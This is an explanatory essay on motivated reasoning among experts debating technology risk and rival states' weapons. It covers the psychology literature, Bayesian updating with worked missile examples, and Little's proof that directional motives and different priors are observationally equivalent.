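# Motivated reasoning in expert debates about technology risk and rival powers

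## What motivated reasoning is and who has a stake in these debates

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that is biased, usually unconsciously, toward a conclusion the reasoner wants for reasons other than its truth. Psychologists have argued about it for decades and have tested it mostly on students. The idea also comes up in debates about dangerous technologies and rival states, where experts keep reaching opposite conclusions.

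Suppose an intelligence agency reports that a rival state has flown a new missile five times and that three of the flights succeeded. An air force colonel, whose service wants money for missile defence, concludes that the rival will have the weapon in service within two years. An arms control campaigner, whose organisation is raising funds for a treaty against such missiles, reads the same report and concludes that the programme is struggling and that there is plenty of time to negotiate. Neither has invented anything, and one of them may well be right, but the colonel dwells on the three successes and the campaigner on the two failures. Each also has a stake, meaning anything a person gains or loses when others accept a conclusion, such as money, standing, membership of a group or a policy goal. The colonel stands to gain a budget, and the campaigner stands to gain a cause that still looks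 winnable.

### How a wish gets into an argument

Much later work builds on the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda called reasoning with either goal motivated, but the term also has a narrower sense that covers only reasoning with a directional goal.

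Accuracy goals mostly improve reasoning. Experimenters create them by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but the instructions had no effect if people heard them only after seeing the evidence. Extra effort also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions let irrelevant details weaken them more than other people did.

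A person with a directional goal also puts effort into the problem, but her search is one-sided. She searches her memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion she wants, combines them into new beliefs where the old ones fall short, and ends with a case she thinks would persuade a neutral observer. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then work out a theory of why people with her character tend to succeed. She does not notice that she would have recalled different memories if she had hoped for a different outcome. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from two other psychologists.

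Kunda stressed that people cannot believe whatever they like. They reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that looks reasonable, and the evidence often forces them to accept an unwelcome one. If all five missile flights had failed, the colonel would have had little evidence for the conclusion he wanted, but three out of five can be read either way. Reports on secret weapons programmes and forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet are often ambiguous too, so wishes can influence conclusions more there than in a dispute that a simple measurement could settle.

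Lying and lobbying can both look like motivated reasoning from the outside. A liar asserts what he does not believe, whereas the colonel would give the same estimate in private. A lobbyist deliberately picks arguments that serve an employer or a cause, and may or may not believe them. The line between lobbying and motivated reasoning can blur, since people who argue a position for long enough can come to believe it. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2019) cites an experiment by two other economists in which people deceived themselves in order to be more persuasive.

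Confirmation bias is the concept closest to motivated reasoning. It means favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A person who expects a war may collect every sign that it is coming, even though she dreads it. Experts usually want their beliefs to be true, because few people enjoy being wrong about something they have published, and this is much of the reason a motive is so hard to prove. Plain error, by contrast, does not favour any particular conclusion. An analyst who mistakes nautical miles for kilometres will understate a missile's range whichever answer she was hoping for, and she will correct the figure when a colleague points out the mistake.

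### Choosing, evaluating and remembering evidence

What people want to believe can affect what they choose to read, how they judge it, and what they later recall. To test the choice of reading, psychologists usually ask participants to state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a shop should keep its manager, and then to pick articles from a list of titles, half of which support their position. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 people. On average, people preferred material that agreed with them by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect by the standards of the field and equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92. If each of 100 people had to choose one of two articles, about 66 would choose the one that agreed with them.

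The preference varied widely around the average. It was 0.51 on issues that touch people's values and 0.24 on other issues; for politics alone it was 0.46. It disappeared when the material came from poor sources. It reversed, to −0.39, when the unwelcome material was more useful for the task, for example when participants were about to debate the issue and needed to know the other side's arguments. That reversal rests on only 11 of the 300 groups in the pooled data, but it makes sense, because a witness preparing for a hostile committee has good reason to read her opponents closely.

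People can read their opponents closely without being open to them. Buder and colleagues (2023), in *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, ran three experiments with 320 German students in a mock discussion forum where they could reply to earlier comments. Students were more likely to reply to a comment the further it was from their own view. This tendency was stronger in forums that favored the student's side, and it was associated with views becoming more extreme. Much public argument between experts now happens in places where anyone can reply, so the classic experiments with lists of titles may describe only part of what experts do.

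In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Taber and Lodge reported two experiments on how people respond to unwelcome arguments presented to them. They recruited 126 students for the first and 136 for the second from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University in New York. The topics were gun control and affirmative action, the policy of giving some preference to disadvantaged groups in hiring and admissions. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to be even-handed and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have strengthened the accuracy goal.

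In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the name of the organisation behind it. The most knowledgeable third, as measured by a quiz on American government, took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened on average six arguments from the Republican Party or the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, and two from the other side.

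In the other task each student rated the strength of eight arguments on one of the two topics, four for and four against, while the computer kept time without the student's knowledge. Across all students the unwelcome arguments took only a second or two longer to read and rate, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among students with strong opinions or good political knowledge the gap was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50 per cent more time. To find out what went on in those seconds, Taber and Lodge had the second group write down their thoughts on four of the arguments. The students produced about two and a half thoughts per argument. They had more to write about the unwelcome arguments, and nearly all of it was attack, while the welcome ones drew fewer thoughts and mostly friendly ones. Students with strong views, and the better informed, also tended to end with more extreme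 opinions than they had started with, although they had rated a balanced set. (Earlier researchers had mostly looked for that last effect without finding it, as Taber and Lodge acknowledge.)

Students who knew little and cared little showed much less of this. Taber and Lodge think these students lacked the motive to defend a position and the knowledge to do it with, not that they were fairer. Knowing how many votes override a presidential veto is very different from knowing about missiles, so whether specialists behave the same way needs separate evidence.

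Taber and Lodge think the students wanted their side to win, but insist that they were trying to be fair and did not know they were failing. They concede that a person who has thought hard about an issue has some reason to trust their own conclusion over a paragraph from a pressure group, and to look longer for the flaw in that paragraph. The four extra seconds of scrutiny recorded by the computer could therefore mean either that the students wanted their side to win or that they simply found the other side's arguments less believable.

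The cleanest experiments on memory concern people's opinions of themselves. Zimmermann gave students in Bonn a short intelligence test, placed each in a group of ten, and told them whether they had scored above or below three randomly drawn members of their group. Because the draw was random, students of equal ability could get good or bad news by luck. About 20 minutes later, all but one of the students in the memory test recalled the news correctly. A month later, about 91 per cent of those with good news recalled it correctly, but only 50 per cent of those with bad news did, and the errors in the second group were in the flattering direction. Recall of the bad news improved when Zimmermann offered a larger payment for a correct answer, so at least some students had pushed it aside and could still retrieve it.

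Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, found the same lopsided recall among 294 people in a French laboratory and 753 in an American survey. They were testing a rival explanation, that cheerful people remember cheerful things, but the pattern held even among people who had just watched a sad film clip. They still describe the motive as disputed, because experimenters can't directly create or remove a wish. *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, a study of teenagers' report cards in mathematics, found a similar pattern. Pupils made more mistakes about their low grades than their high ones, and remembered their grades more flatteringly when more time had passed before the survey.

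People's IQ scores are more personal to them than a rival power's missiles. For memory of arguments on public issues, Hart and colleagues cite an earlier pooled estimate of 0.23, and add that weak methods in the older studies inflated even that figure. Current evidence suggests that experts' wishes affect what they read more than what they later remember, though the effect on memory is harder to detect because nobody records which reports a person has forgotten.

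### Updating by odds

Two people can disagree after reading the same report without any wish being at work, and a little arithmetic shows how. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. It is easiest to handle as odds, so that a probability of 75 per cent becomes 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is a single multiplication:

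new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before the report the colonel puts the chance that the rival's missile will enter service within two years at 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, and the campaigner puts it at 20 per cent, or 1 to 4. Suppose also that a record like three successes in five flights would appear in 60 of every 100 programmes that are two years from service, and in 30 of every 100 that are further away. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, which is 2, so each person's odds double. The colonel moves to 6 to 1, about 86 per cent, and the campaigner to 2 to 4, about 33 per cent. Both have calculated correctly and moved in the same direction, but they are still more than 50 points apart.

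A directional goal can distort the likelihood ratio. If the campaigner persuades herself that the rival staged the flights for show, and that the successes are therefore no evidence about the programme, her ratio falls to 1 and she stays at 20 per cent. If the colonel decides that the two failures were deliberate tests to destruction, he may double his ratio to 4 and arrive at odds of 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. A directional goal can also have an earlier effect, by influencing which reports a person counts as evidence.

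An outsider who hears only "92 per cent" cannot tell which of these things happened. A different colonel, who began at 6 to 1 and used the honest ratio of 2, would reach the same figure. This is called observational equivalence, meaning that two explanations, here a motive and a different prior, predict the same observed beliefs. The two readers can at least use the report to argue about the likelihood ratio. Asking each for a ratio as well as a conclusion is often the quickest way to find where they disagree.

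### Who has what at stake

Nearly everyone who knows enough to speak on these questions has a stake in them, if only because they usually work in the field. The table lists typical stakes for the groups that appear most often. Most of these stakes could bias a person in more than one direction.

| Group | What they can gain or lose | Conclusions this can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build the technology | Sales, investment, public contracts, the burden of regulation | The product is safe; it is also very powerful; a rival is close behind, so rules should stay light. An established firm may gain from talk of danger if licences keep newcomers out |
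| Safety advocates | Donations, jobs in organisations founded to meet the danger, standing among colleagues, the policy they work for | The danger is large and near; rivals would accept limits if someone asked them |
| Critics of the warnings | Readers, a name for sober judgement, attention and money for other problems | The warnings exaggerate; the technology does less than its makers claim |
| Armed services | Budgets, posts, missions, the lives of their own people | The rival is strong or gaining; the weapons the service already likes are the right answer |
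| Officials | Promotion, blame for a missed threat or a wasted programme, loyalty to a minister's policy | The threat is serious enough to justify action; or the present policy is working |
| Academics | Grants, citations, access to government, theories already in print | Events bear out the theory; the field deserves more attention |

Several of these stakes can encourage threat inflation, which means presenting or believing a rival to be stronger or more hostile than the evidence supports. Others favour underestimating the threat. An official who has spent years on a policy of engagement has as strong an interest in the rival being friendly as the colonel has in it being dangerous.

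A stake can also supply an accuracy goal. The pilots who would have to fly against the missile need to know how well it works, and an investor who misjudges a machine loses money on it. The same air force may therefore have reason to overrate the weapon when it asks for funds and to judge it accurately when it plans a mission. We can't tell which of these a particular officer had in mind just from knowing who employed him.

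## Deciding what a charge of bias can prove

Taber and Lodge's students were trying to be fair and still favoured their own side. The phrase "all reasoning is motivated", which people often use to say that everyone in a policy dispute reasons toward the answer they want, can mean several things. Only the most extreme meaning would justify ignoring both the colonel and the campaigner, though people sometimes use the phrase as a reason to stop listening to experts altogether.

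The claim that all reasoning is motivated can mean that all thinking serves some goal. An analyst who counts missile flights has a reason for counting them, even if she only wants the right number. It can also mean that people's wants always influence their conclusions somewhat, so that the colonel's estimate is at least a little higher than it would have been if he had worked somewhere else. Or it can mean that people's wants determine their conclusions regardless of the evidence, so that the colonel would have predicted a working missile even after five failures in five flights. People can easily argue for the weakest of these claims and then talk as if they had proved the strongest.

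### Is all thinking wishful?

In *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking* (2020), Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston reject the usual view that cognition and motivation compete. They combine two theories. The first is about people's desires concerning knowledge itself, such as the need for closure, which *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) defined as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. A person with a strong need for closure wants an answer quickly and wants to keep it, but may not mind which answer it is. The second is active inference, Friston's theory that the brain predicts what it will sense and then acts to make those predictions come true.

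*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) explains active inference using the example of wanting a cup of coffee. On this account, wanting coffee amounts to predicting that you will be drinking some. You have no coffee, so the prediction is wrong, and you correct the error by going to get some. If you don't know where the coffee is, you first reduce your uncertainty by searching the cupboards. In both cases you seek out the observations you wish for. Fisher and Hohwy therefore argue that thinking is a kind of inference, that inference involves choosing what to observe next, and that this choice always depends on a preference, even if only for finding out.

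That supports little more than the claim that all thinking serves a goal. A wish to find out is only what Kunda called an accuracy goal. Fisher and Hohwy call this sense of "wishful" normatively neutral, and point out that it allows a person to wish for doom and gloom. A campaigner who dreads the missile and keeps finding signs of it would count as a wishful thinker, although in ordinary speech she would be called the opposite.

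The main objection is that this makes the word "wishful" too broad to distinguish one thought from another. If every thought is wishful, then the colonel's estimate is wishful in the same sense as a correct conversion of nautical miles into kilometres, and calling it wishful is no criticism. Some critics even doubt that the theory can describe wanting at all, since people can want things they firmly expect not to get. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, replies that the sharp division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He treats a desire as an inference from how a person's feelings are changing to how much confidence she places in particular courses of action. Even if that explains how the theory can accommodate desires, it doesn't show whether a desire has distorted any particular estimate.

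Fisher and Hohwy also ask how anyone could know anything if all thinking were wishful. They answer that the facts limit wishful thinking, since expecting coffee doesn't help if there is none in the house. But they expect many biases to survive as long as a person's observations don't contradict them too badly. This is less reassuring about experts on rival states. Someone who is wrong about the coffee finds out within minutes, but the campaigner, who also can't change the result by expecting it, may wait years for the next missile flight.

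### Reasoning as a way to persuade

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that people evolved the ability to reason, meaning to consciously work out reasons for a conclusion, mainly so that they could argue with each other. The theory predicts that people will be one-sided when they produce arguments, because a speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against her own view. It also predicts that people will be much fairer when they judge someone else's arguments and have nothing to defend, because a listener who wants to be well informed needs to tell good arguments from bad.

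Some of their best evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4. Only about 10 per cent of people get it right on their own, but the figure reached 80 per cent in some experiments where people discussed the puzzle in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them.

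In another version, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. Participants whose own group the stereotype portrayed unfavourably answered correctly more than 50 per cent of the time, while everyone else stayed below 20 per cent. Their directional goal, to prove the rule wrong, improved their reasoning because it led them to look for the card that could disprove the rule, which is what the puzzle requires.

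Mercier and Sperber's theory supports the claim that people argue for opinions they already hold, which is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning. They reject the idea that people's desires determine their conclusions, and cite experiments in which people took a fake medical test. Participants who got a worrying result looked for reasons to doubt the test, and a high rate of false alarms was given more weight when the news was bad than when it was good. If wishes produced beliefs directly, participants could have dismissed the test without looking for reasons.

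In a commentary printed with the article, the philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran objected that if reasoning is for persuading, the success of groups is odd, because discussion should make people quicker at defending what they already think, not more willing to give it up. They suggested that reasoning may instead be a tool for private deliberation, modelled on conversation. Mercier and Sperber replied that arguing would be pointless if listeners could not recognise a good argument, so reasoning evolved partly to make people change their minds. They also asked why a tool for private thought would take the form of a two-sided argument, when programmers who build reasoning software typically do without one.

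The reply explains why groups can do well, but policy disputes rarely resemble the card puzzle. The puzzle's answer is easy to verify once someone points it out, and nobody's budget depends on it. Mercier and Sperber also accept that when people who already agree discuss a question, they tend to become more convinced, because nobody challenges the arguments. The colonel's planning staff and the campaigner's office may both be groups of people who already agree.

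### Can wishful thinking follow Bayes's rule?

The rule for updating by odds seems to leave no room for wishes to influence belief. In *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, Tappin and Gadsby (2019) defended the view that human beliefs approximately follow this rule, but they conceded that real evidence of motivated reasoning would clearly challenge that view. The philosopher Daniel Williams quoted this concession in *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019) and argued that motivated reasoning appears to be everywhere.

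In 2024 the psychologists Melnikoff and Strohminger rejected the assumption, shared by both sides, that wishful thinking and Bayesian updating are incompatible. They argued that a person with a goal has evidence other people lack, because she treats her feelings as information when events go better or worse for the goal than she expected. Two people with the same prior can therefore see the same external evidence, calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

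Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colonel and the campaigner both start at even odds that the missile works, and both give the flight report a likelihood ratio of 2. The colonel feels satisfaction at the three successes, takes that feeling as further evidence that the missile works, and multiplies by another 1.5. The campaigner feels that something about the report is wrong and divides by 1.5. The colonel ends at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and the campaigner at 4 to 3, or 57 per cent.

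People can apply Bayes's rule correctly to likelihood ratios that are wrong. The colonel's satisfaction came from the report, so he counted the report twice when he treated that satisfaction as extra evidence. A defender can reply that feelings sometimes carry information, as when an engineer is uneasy about a test before she can say what is wrong with it, and that the argument was only that such reasoning is compatible with Bayes's rule. This is fair, but it means that a belief can be Bayesian in this sense and still be distorted by a wish.

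Another worry is that any belief could be made to look Bayesian by assuming enough hidden feelings. Melnikoff and Strohminger tried to address this with five experiments testing whether such feelings drive changes in belief. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) fully reproduced the results of the first two after rewriting part of the analysis code. The findings of the first three also held when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They could find no data for the fourth and could only partly reproduce the fifth. So there is decent evidence that wants influence conclusions in this way, but none that they always override other evidence. A feeling with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would make little difference against a test with a ratio of 100.

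### Often, but not always

In *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli offers a model in which evidence and desires both influence what a person believes. She unconsciously estimates how probable each hypothesis is, then adopts the belief with the best expected consequences for her, much as Pascal recommended believing in God because of what there was to gain. She is aware only of a sincere belief.

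Take an official who unconsciously puts the chance that the missile will be ready within two years at 30 per cent. On a scale where being right is worth 10 to her, a false alarm is worth 6, because nobody loses a job over a defence that proved unnecessary, and a missed threat is worth 0. The expected values are:

believing the missile is coming: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

believing it is not: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0

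She therefore believes that the missile is coming, although she unconsciously estimates that it probably isn't. If the evidence had implied a 10 per cent chance, believing in the threat would have had a value of 6.4 and dismissing it 9.0, so she would have dismissed it. She would also dismiss it at 30 per cent if she had a stronger accuracy goal. If being right were worth 20 to her whether or not the missile was coming, the values would be 10.2 for believing and 14 for dismissing.

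The official leans toward believing in the missile, though she does not want it to exist, because missing a real missile would be worse for her than believing in one that does not exist. Rigoli cites an experiment in which participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are deadly. They rated the child more likely to pick a deadly apple when the father could respond to their estimate by building a fence than when he could do nothing. People who warn about dangerous technologies may overestimate the danger for the same reason, even if they do not want a disaster.

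The model's weakness is that someone free to choose the values can make it fit almost any belief. Rigoli has to assume, for example, that the value of a reward levels off as the reward grows. Otherwise the model would imply that people could believe Putin was president of the United States if offered a billion dollars to do so. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the model cannot itself show that evidence limits what people believe.

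The evidence supports the claim that wants often influence judgement much better than the claim that they always do. Strueder and Park, in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, found that people needed less evidence to predict an outcome they wanted, and more readily interpreted evidence as pointing to it. But Rigoli reports that reviews of research on probability judgements have found people too optimistic in some studies, too pessimistic in others, and neither in the rest. The philosopher Neil Levy, replying to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*, argues that even bad beliefs are largely the product of rational processes, because good thinking depends on other people. If Levy is right, a person who trusts the wrong sources can go badly wrong without wanting to.

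### When the evidence is unwelcome

Researchers can test the claim that people's wants settle their conclusions whatever the evidence, because it predicts that people will refuse to accept facts they don't like. The best-known support for it was the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the error more strongly. In an experiment published in 2010, American conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found none that backfired. People generally moved toward the facts, including facts that were awkward for their own side.

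These participants were members of the public reading short corrections, not specialists defending their life's work. Mercier and Sperber cite research showing that political experts explain away their failed predictions. Accepting a fact is also a smaller step than changing one's mind about a policy, since a person can concede that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still think the invasion was right. But someone who believed only what they wanted to believe would not concede even the fact. Zimmermann's students also accepted bad news about their intelligence at first.

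The claim that wants settle every conclusion, whatever the evidence, also undermines itself. If it is true, its supporters believe it because they want to, and would do so even if every experiment had gone the other way. The claim could still be true, since people sometimes hold true beliefs for bad reasons, but nobody could have good grounds for asserting it. The milder claims don't have this problem. When a commentator pointed out that Mercier and Sperber's theory must apply to them too, they agreed that they had quite possibly shown confirmation bias in arguing for it. They could admit this without giving up the theory because they also held that other people can judge an argument on its merits.

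### Where a belief came from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false. Two examples are "the colonel wants money for missile defence, so the missile isn't coming" and "she has nothing to gain, so she must be right". The people who solved the card puzzle because they disliked the stereotype were motivated but still correct.

Philosophers have argued about a harder version of the problem, in which a person discovers that one of her own beliefs has an irrelevant cause. G. A. Cohen, who trained at Oxford, noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen accepted it, and suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. It seems he should have become less confident, because his choice of university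 had nothing to do with whether the distinction was sound. But people also owe many of their best beliefs to luck. Someone born in 1990 has no reason to doubt that germs cause disease just because she would probably have believed something else if she had been born in 1690.

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White argued that learning about such a cause usually adds little to the more familiar worry that equally capable people disagree. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) proposed that a person should lose confidence to the extent that she has good reason, independent of the disputed belief, to think she is mistaken. This test works well for the colonel. His employer doesn't by itself show that he is wrong, but if his office had predicted the last six rival missiles years too early, that would be a good independent reason for doubt.

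### Trusting a person and checking an argument

Whether a speaker's motive matters depends on how much the listener has to take on trust. Mercier and Sperber say that, to avoid being misled, people judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and check whether the message fits what they already know. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. Listeners who rely on testimony have to trust the speaker, but they can judge an argument without that trust to the extent that they can check its steps.

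Suppose the colonel says that he has seen secret intelligence, which he cannot show anyone, and that the missile will be in service within two years. The listener had put the chance of this at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If a disinterested officer would say this in 80 per cent of cases where it was true and 10 per cent of cases where it was false, his testimony would have a likelihood ratio of 8, and the listener should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If an officer with the colonel's stake would say it in 96 per cent of cases where it was true and 60 per cent of cases where it was false, the ratio would be only 1.6, and the listener should move to about 29 per cent. The colonel's motive makes his testimony much weaker evidence, but the testimony still raises the chance that the missile is coming.

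The same numbers show why people take notice when someone speaks against their own interest. If the colonel instead says that the missile will not be ready, he is saying something he would say in 40 per cent of cases where it is true and only 4 per cent of cases where it is false, a ratio of 10. For the disinterested officer, the figures are 90 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

An argument that one can check is different, as a recent dispute about bias among researchers illustrates. Borjas and Breznau reported that researchers' ideology influences their empirical findings. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced their numbers, but found that the result depended on a coding error. The error had effectively excluded 80 data points, from four research teams, that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Once they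 corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A suspicious reader might say that social scientists would naturally like to clear their profession of bias. Perhaps they would, but anyone with the data and the code can see whether the 80 data points were missing, so the motive is beside the point. (A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that ideology had no effect either.)

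Most expert arguments mix claims that readers can check with claims they have to trust. A reader of the missile report can check that three successes in five flights is 60 per cent, but has to trust that there were only five flights. An expert's motive is a good reason to ask what their case has left out, even if what it includes is accurate. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues suspect motives on both sides of the debate about AI, but they add that attributing a motive to the critics "doesn't refute these arguments", and then examine the arguments themselves.

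### Making and answering the charge

Before accusing someone of bias, a critic should identify the step in the argument they doubt and check it if they can. If the step is wrong, the critic should point out the error and leave out the motive, because the error is enough. If it is right, the critic should accept it, whatever the speaker stands to gain. If the critic can't check it, they should say what they are taking on trust and what the speaker stands to gain, and estimate how often someone in that position would say the same thing if it were false. They should then discount claims from people on their own side with a comparable stake by the same amount. A charge of bias that would apply equally to any conclusion the speaker might have reached is not worth making. A one-sided conclusion doesn't show by itself that a motive produced it, because someone with different prior beliefs could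 reach the same conclusion without that motive.

Someone accused of bias can best respond by admitting their stake and reducing what others have to take on trust. The colonel could publish the dates and results of every flight, including the ones that don't help him. If the evidence has to stay secret, he could let a cleared engineer who opposes missile defence read the file and say whether it supports his estimate. Listing the accuser's motives usually achieves little, and so does insisting on one's own honesty, since motivated reasoners are mostly honest.

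## Telling motivated reasoning from different prior beliefs

Suppose an engineer with no ties to either side studies the rival's missile and reports that its guidance system does not work. The colonel finds fault with her methods and still believes the missile works, while the campaigner thinks the report is excellent. Different priors can make people disagree about the quality of a report, as well as about the missile, even if they don't want a particular answer. Such a disagreement may still look as if each person is protecting a conclusion they want.

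Suppose both readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer is careful. A careful engineer always gets the right answer, and a careless one is right half the time. Before reading the report, the colonel thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the guidance works, and the campaigner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. The engineer concludes that it does not work. For the colonel, a careful engineer had a 10 per cent chance of reaching this verdict and a careless one had a 50 per cent chance. The odds that she was careful are therefore 10 to 50, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. For the campaigner, the odds are 90 to 50, or about 64 per cent. Both readers have followed Bayes's rule, even though the colonel now thinks the report is probably shoddy.

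The report still lowers the colonel's estimate of the chance that the guidance works from 90 to 75 per cent, and the campaigner's from 10 to about 4. So someone can criticise evidence and still accept much of it, and people sometimes do. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than other participants did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

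### Distrust without a motive

Scientists also rate evidence more highly when it agrees with what they already believe. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found this effect when he asked graduate students in the sciences, and then practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, to judge research reports. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler concluded from a Bayesian analysis that the pattern might be defensible. Someone who has good reason to think that telepathy does not exist also has good reason to suspect a mistake in an experiment that appears to find it.

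In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) applied this point to research on why American Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change. They argue that to show a motive is at work, a researcher has to document that a person has a directional goal and is processing information in a way that serves it. Most of the studies they reviewed had documented neither. In one study, people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have wanted to hear that they were right or thought those media were more reliable. In another, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among knowledgeable Republicans, who may have been defending their side or may already have distrusted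 climate scientists.

Even a person who moves away from a message may be trying to be accurate. In a third study, Republicans read one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for more government action on climate change, and three of the messages reduced their support for such action. Druckman and McGrath point out that it can be sensible to do the opposite of what a speaker recommends if you think he is well informed but has interests opposed to yours.

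The difference matters when trying to change someone's mind. A person who distrusts a source may listen to a better one, but a person with a directional goal will find fault with that one too, unless the goal changes.

But distrust of a source can itself come from a wish. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), the political scientist Andrew Little considers a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. The reader has no feelings about the newspaper, but if he wants to keep thinking well of the politician and wants his beliefs to fit together, he can conclude that the newspaper is biased. The colonel may dismiss the engineer for the same reason. If asked why he rejects her report, he will therefore talk about her competence whether or not a wish is involved.

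### How a wish can look exactly like a prior

Little (2021) proved in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, in one natural model of belief, it is impossible to tell from how people respond to evidence whether they have a directional goal. A version of the paper appeared in *Political Behavior* in 2025.

The model, which he also sets out in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022), gives a person both an accuracy goal and a directional goal. Take a claim that is either true or false. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports, p the probability that the person ends up believing, and v the strength of her wish for the claim to be true. She settles, usually without knowing it, on the p that makes this expression as large as possible:

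v × p − [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term is the satisfaction she gets from believing the claim. The part in square brackets is the cost of departing from the evidence. Mathematicians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when p equals q and grows as the two move apart. To find the best p, take the slope of the whole expression with respect to p and set it to zero:

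v − ln(p/q) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0

Rearranging this gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + v, which is the same as:

believed odds = eᵛ × odds supported by the evidence

So the wish multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the wish multiplies the odds by 4, which corresponds to a v of about 1.39. The person then believes the claim at odds of 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. This is her best compromise because it gives the first expression its highest value. The expression equals 0.28 if she believes the 20 per cent that the evidence supports, 0.47 at 50 per cent, and 0.28 again at 80 per cent, because moving from 50 to 80 per cent adds more cost than satisfaction.

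Now suppose a report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence then supports odds of 3 to 4, and the wish multiplies them by 4 to give 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A person with no wish who had started at 50 per cent would also reach 3 to 1. The two results always match because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Multiplying by 4 for the wish after the report has the same effect as multiplying the prior odds by 4 before it arrives.

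Little calls this second person the first one's "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". She is an imaginary person with no directional goal. Her prior is the belief that the motivated person already holds, so their beliefs match after any evidence. The table adds a second report with a likelihood ratio of one sixth, which counts against the claim.

| | What the evidence supports | Person whose wish multiplies the odds by 4 | Person with no wish who started at 50% |
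|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| After a report with a ratio of 3 | 3 to 4 (43%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| After another with a ratio of 1/6 | 1 to 8 (11%) | 1 to 2 (33%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |

An observer who could see the first column would spot the wish at once, but people report only what they believe.

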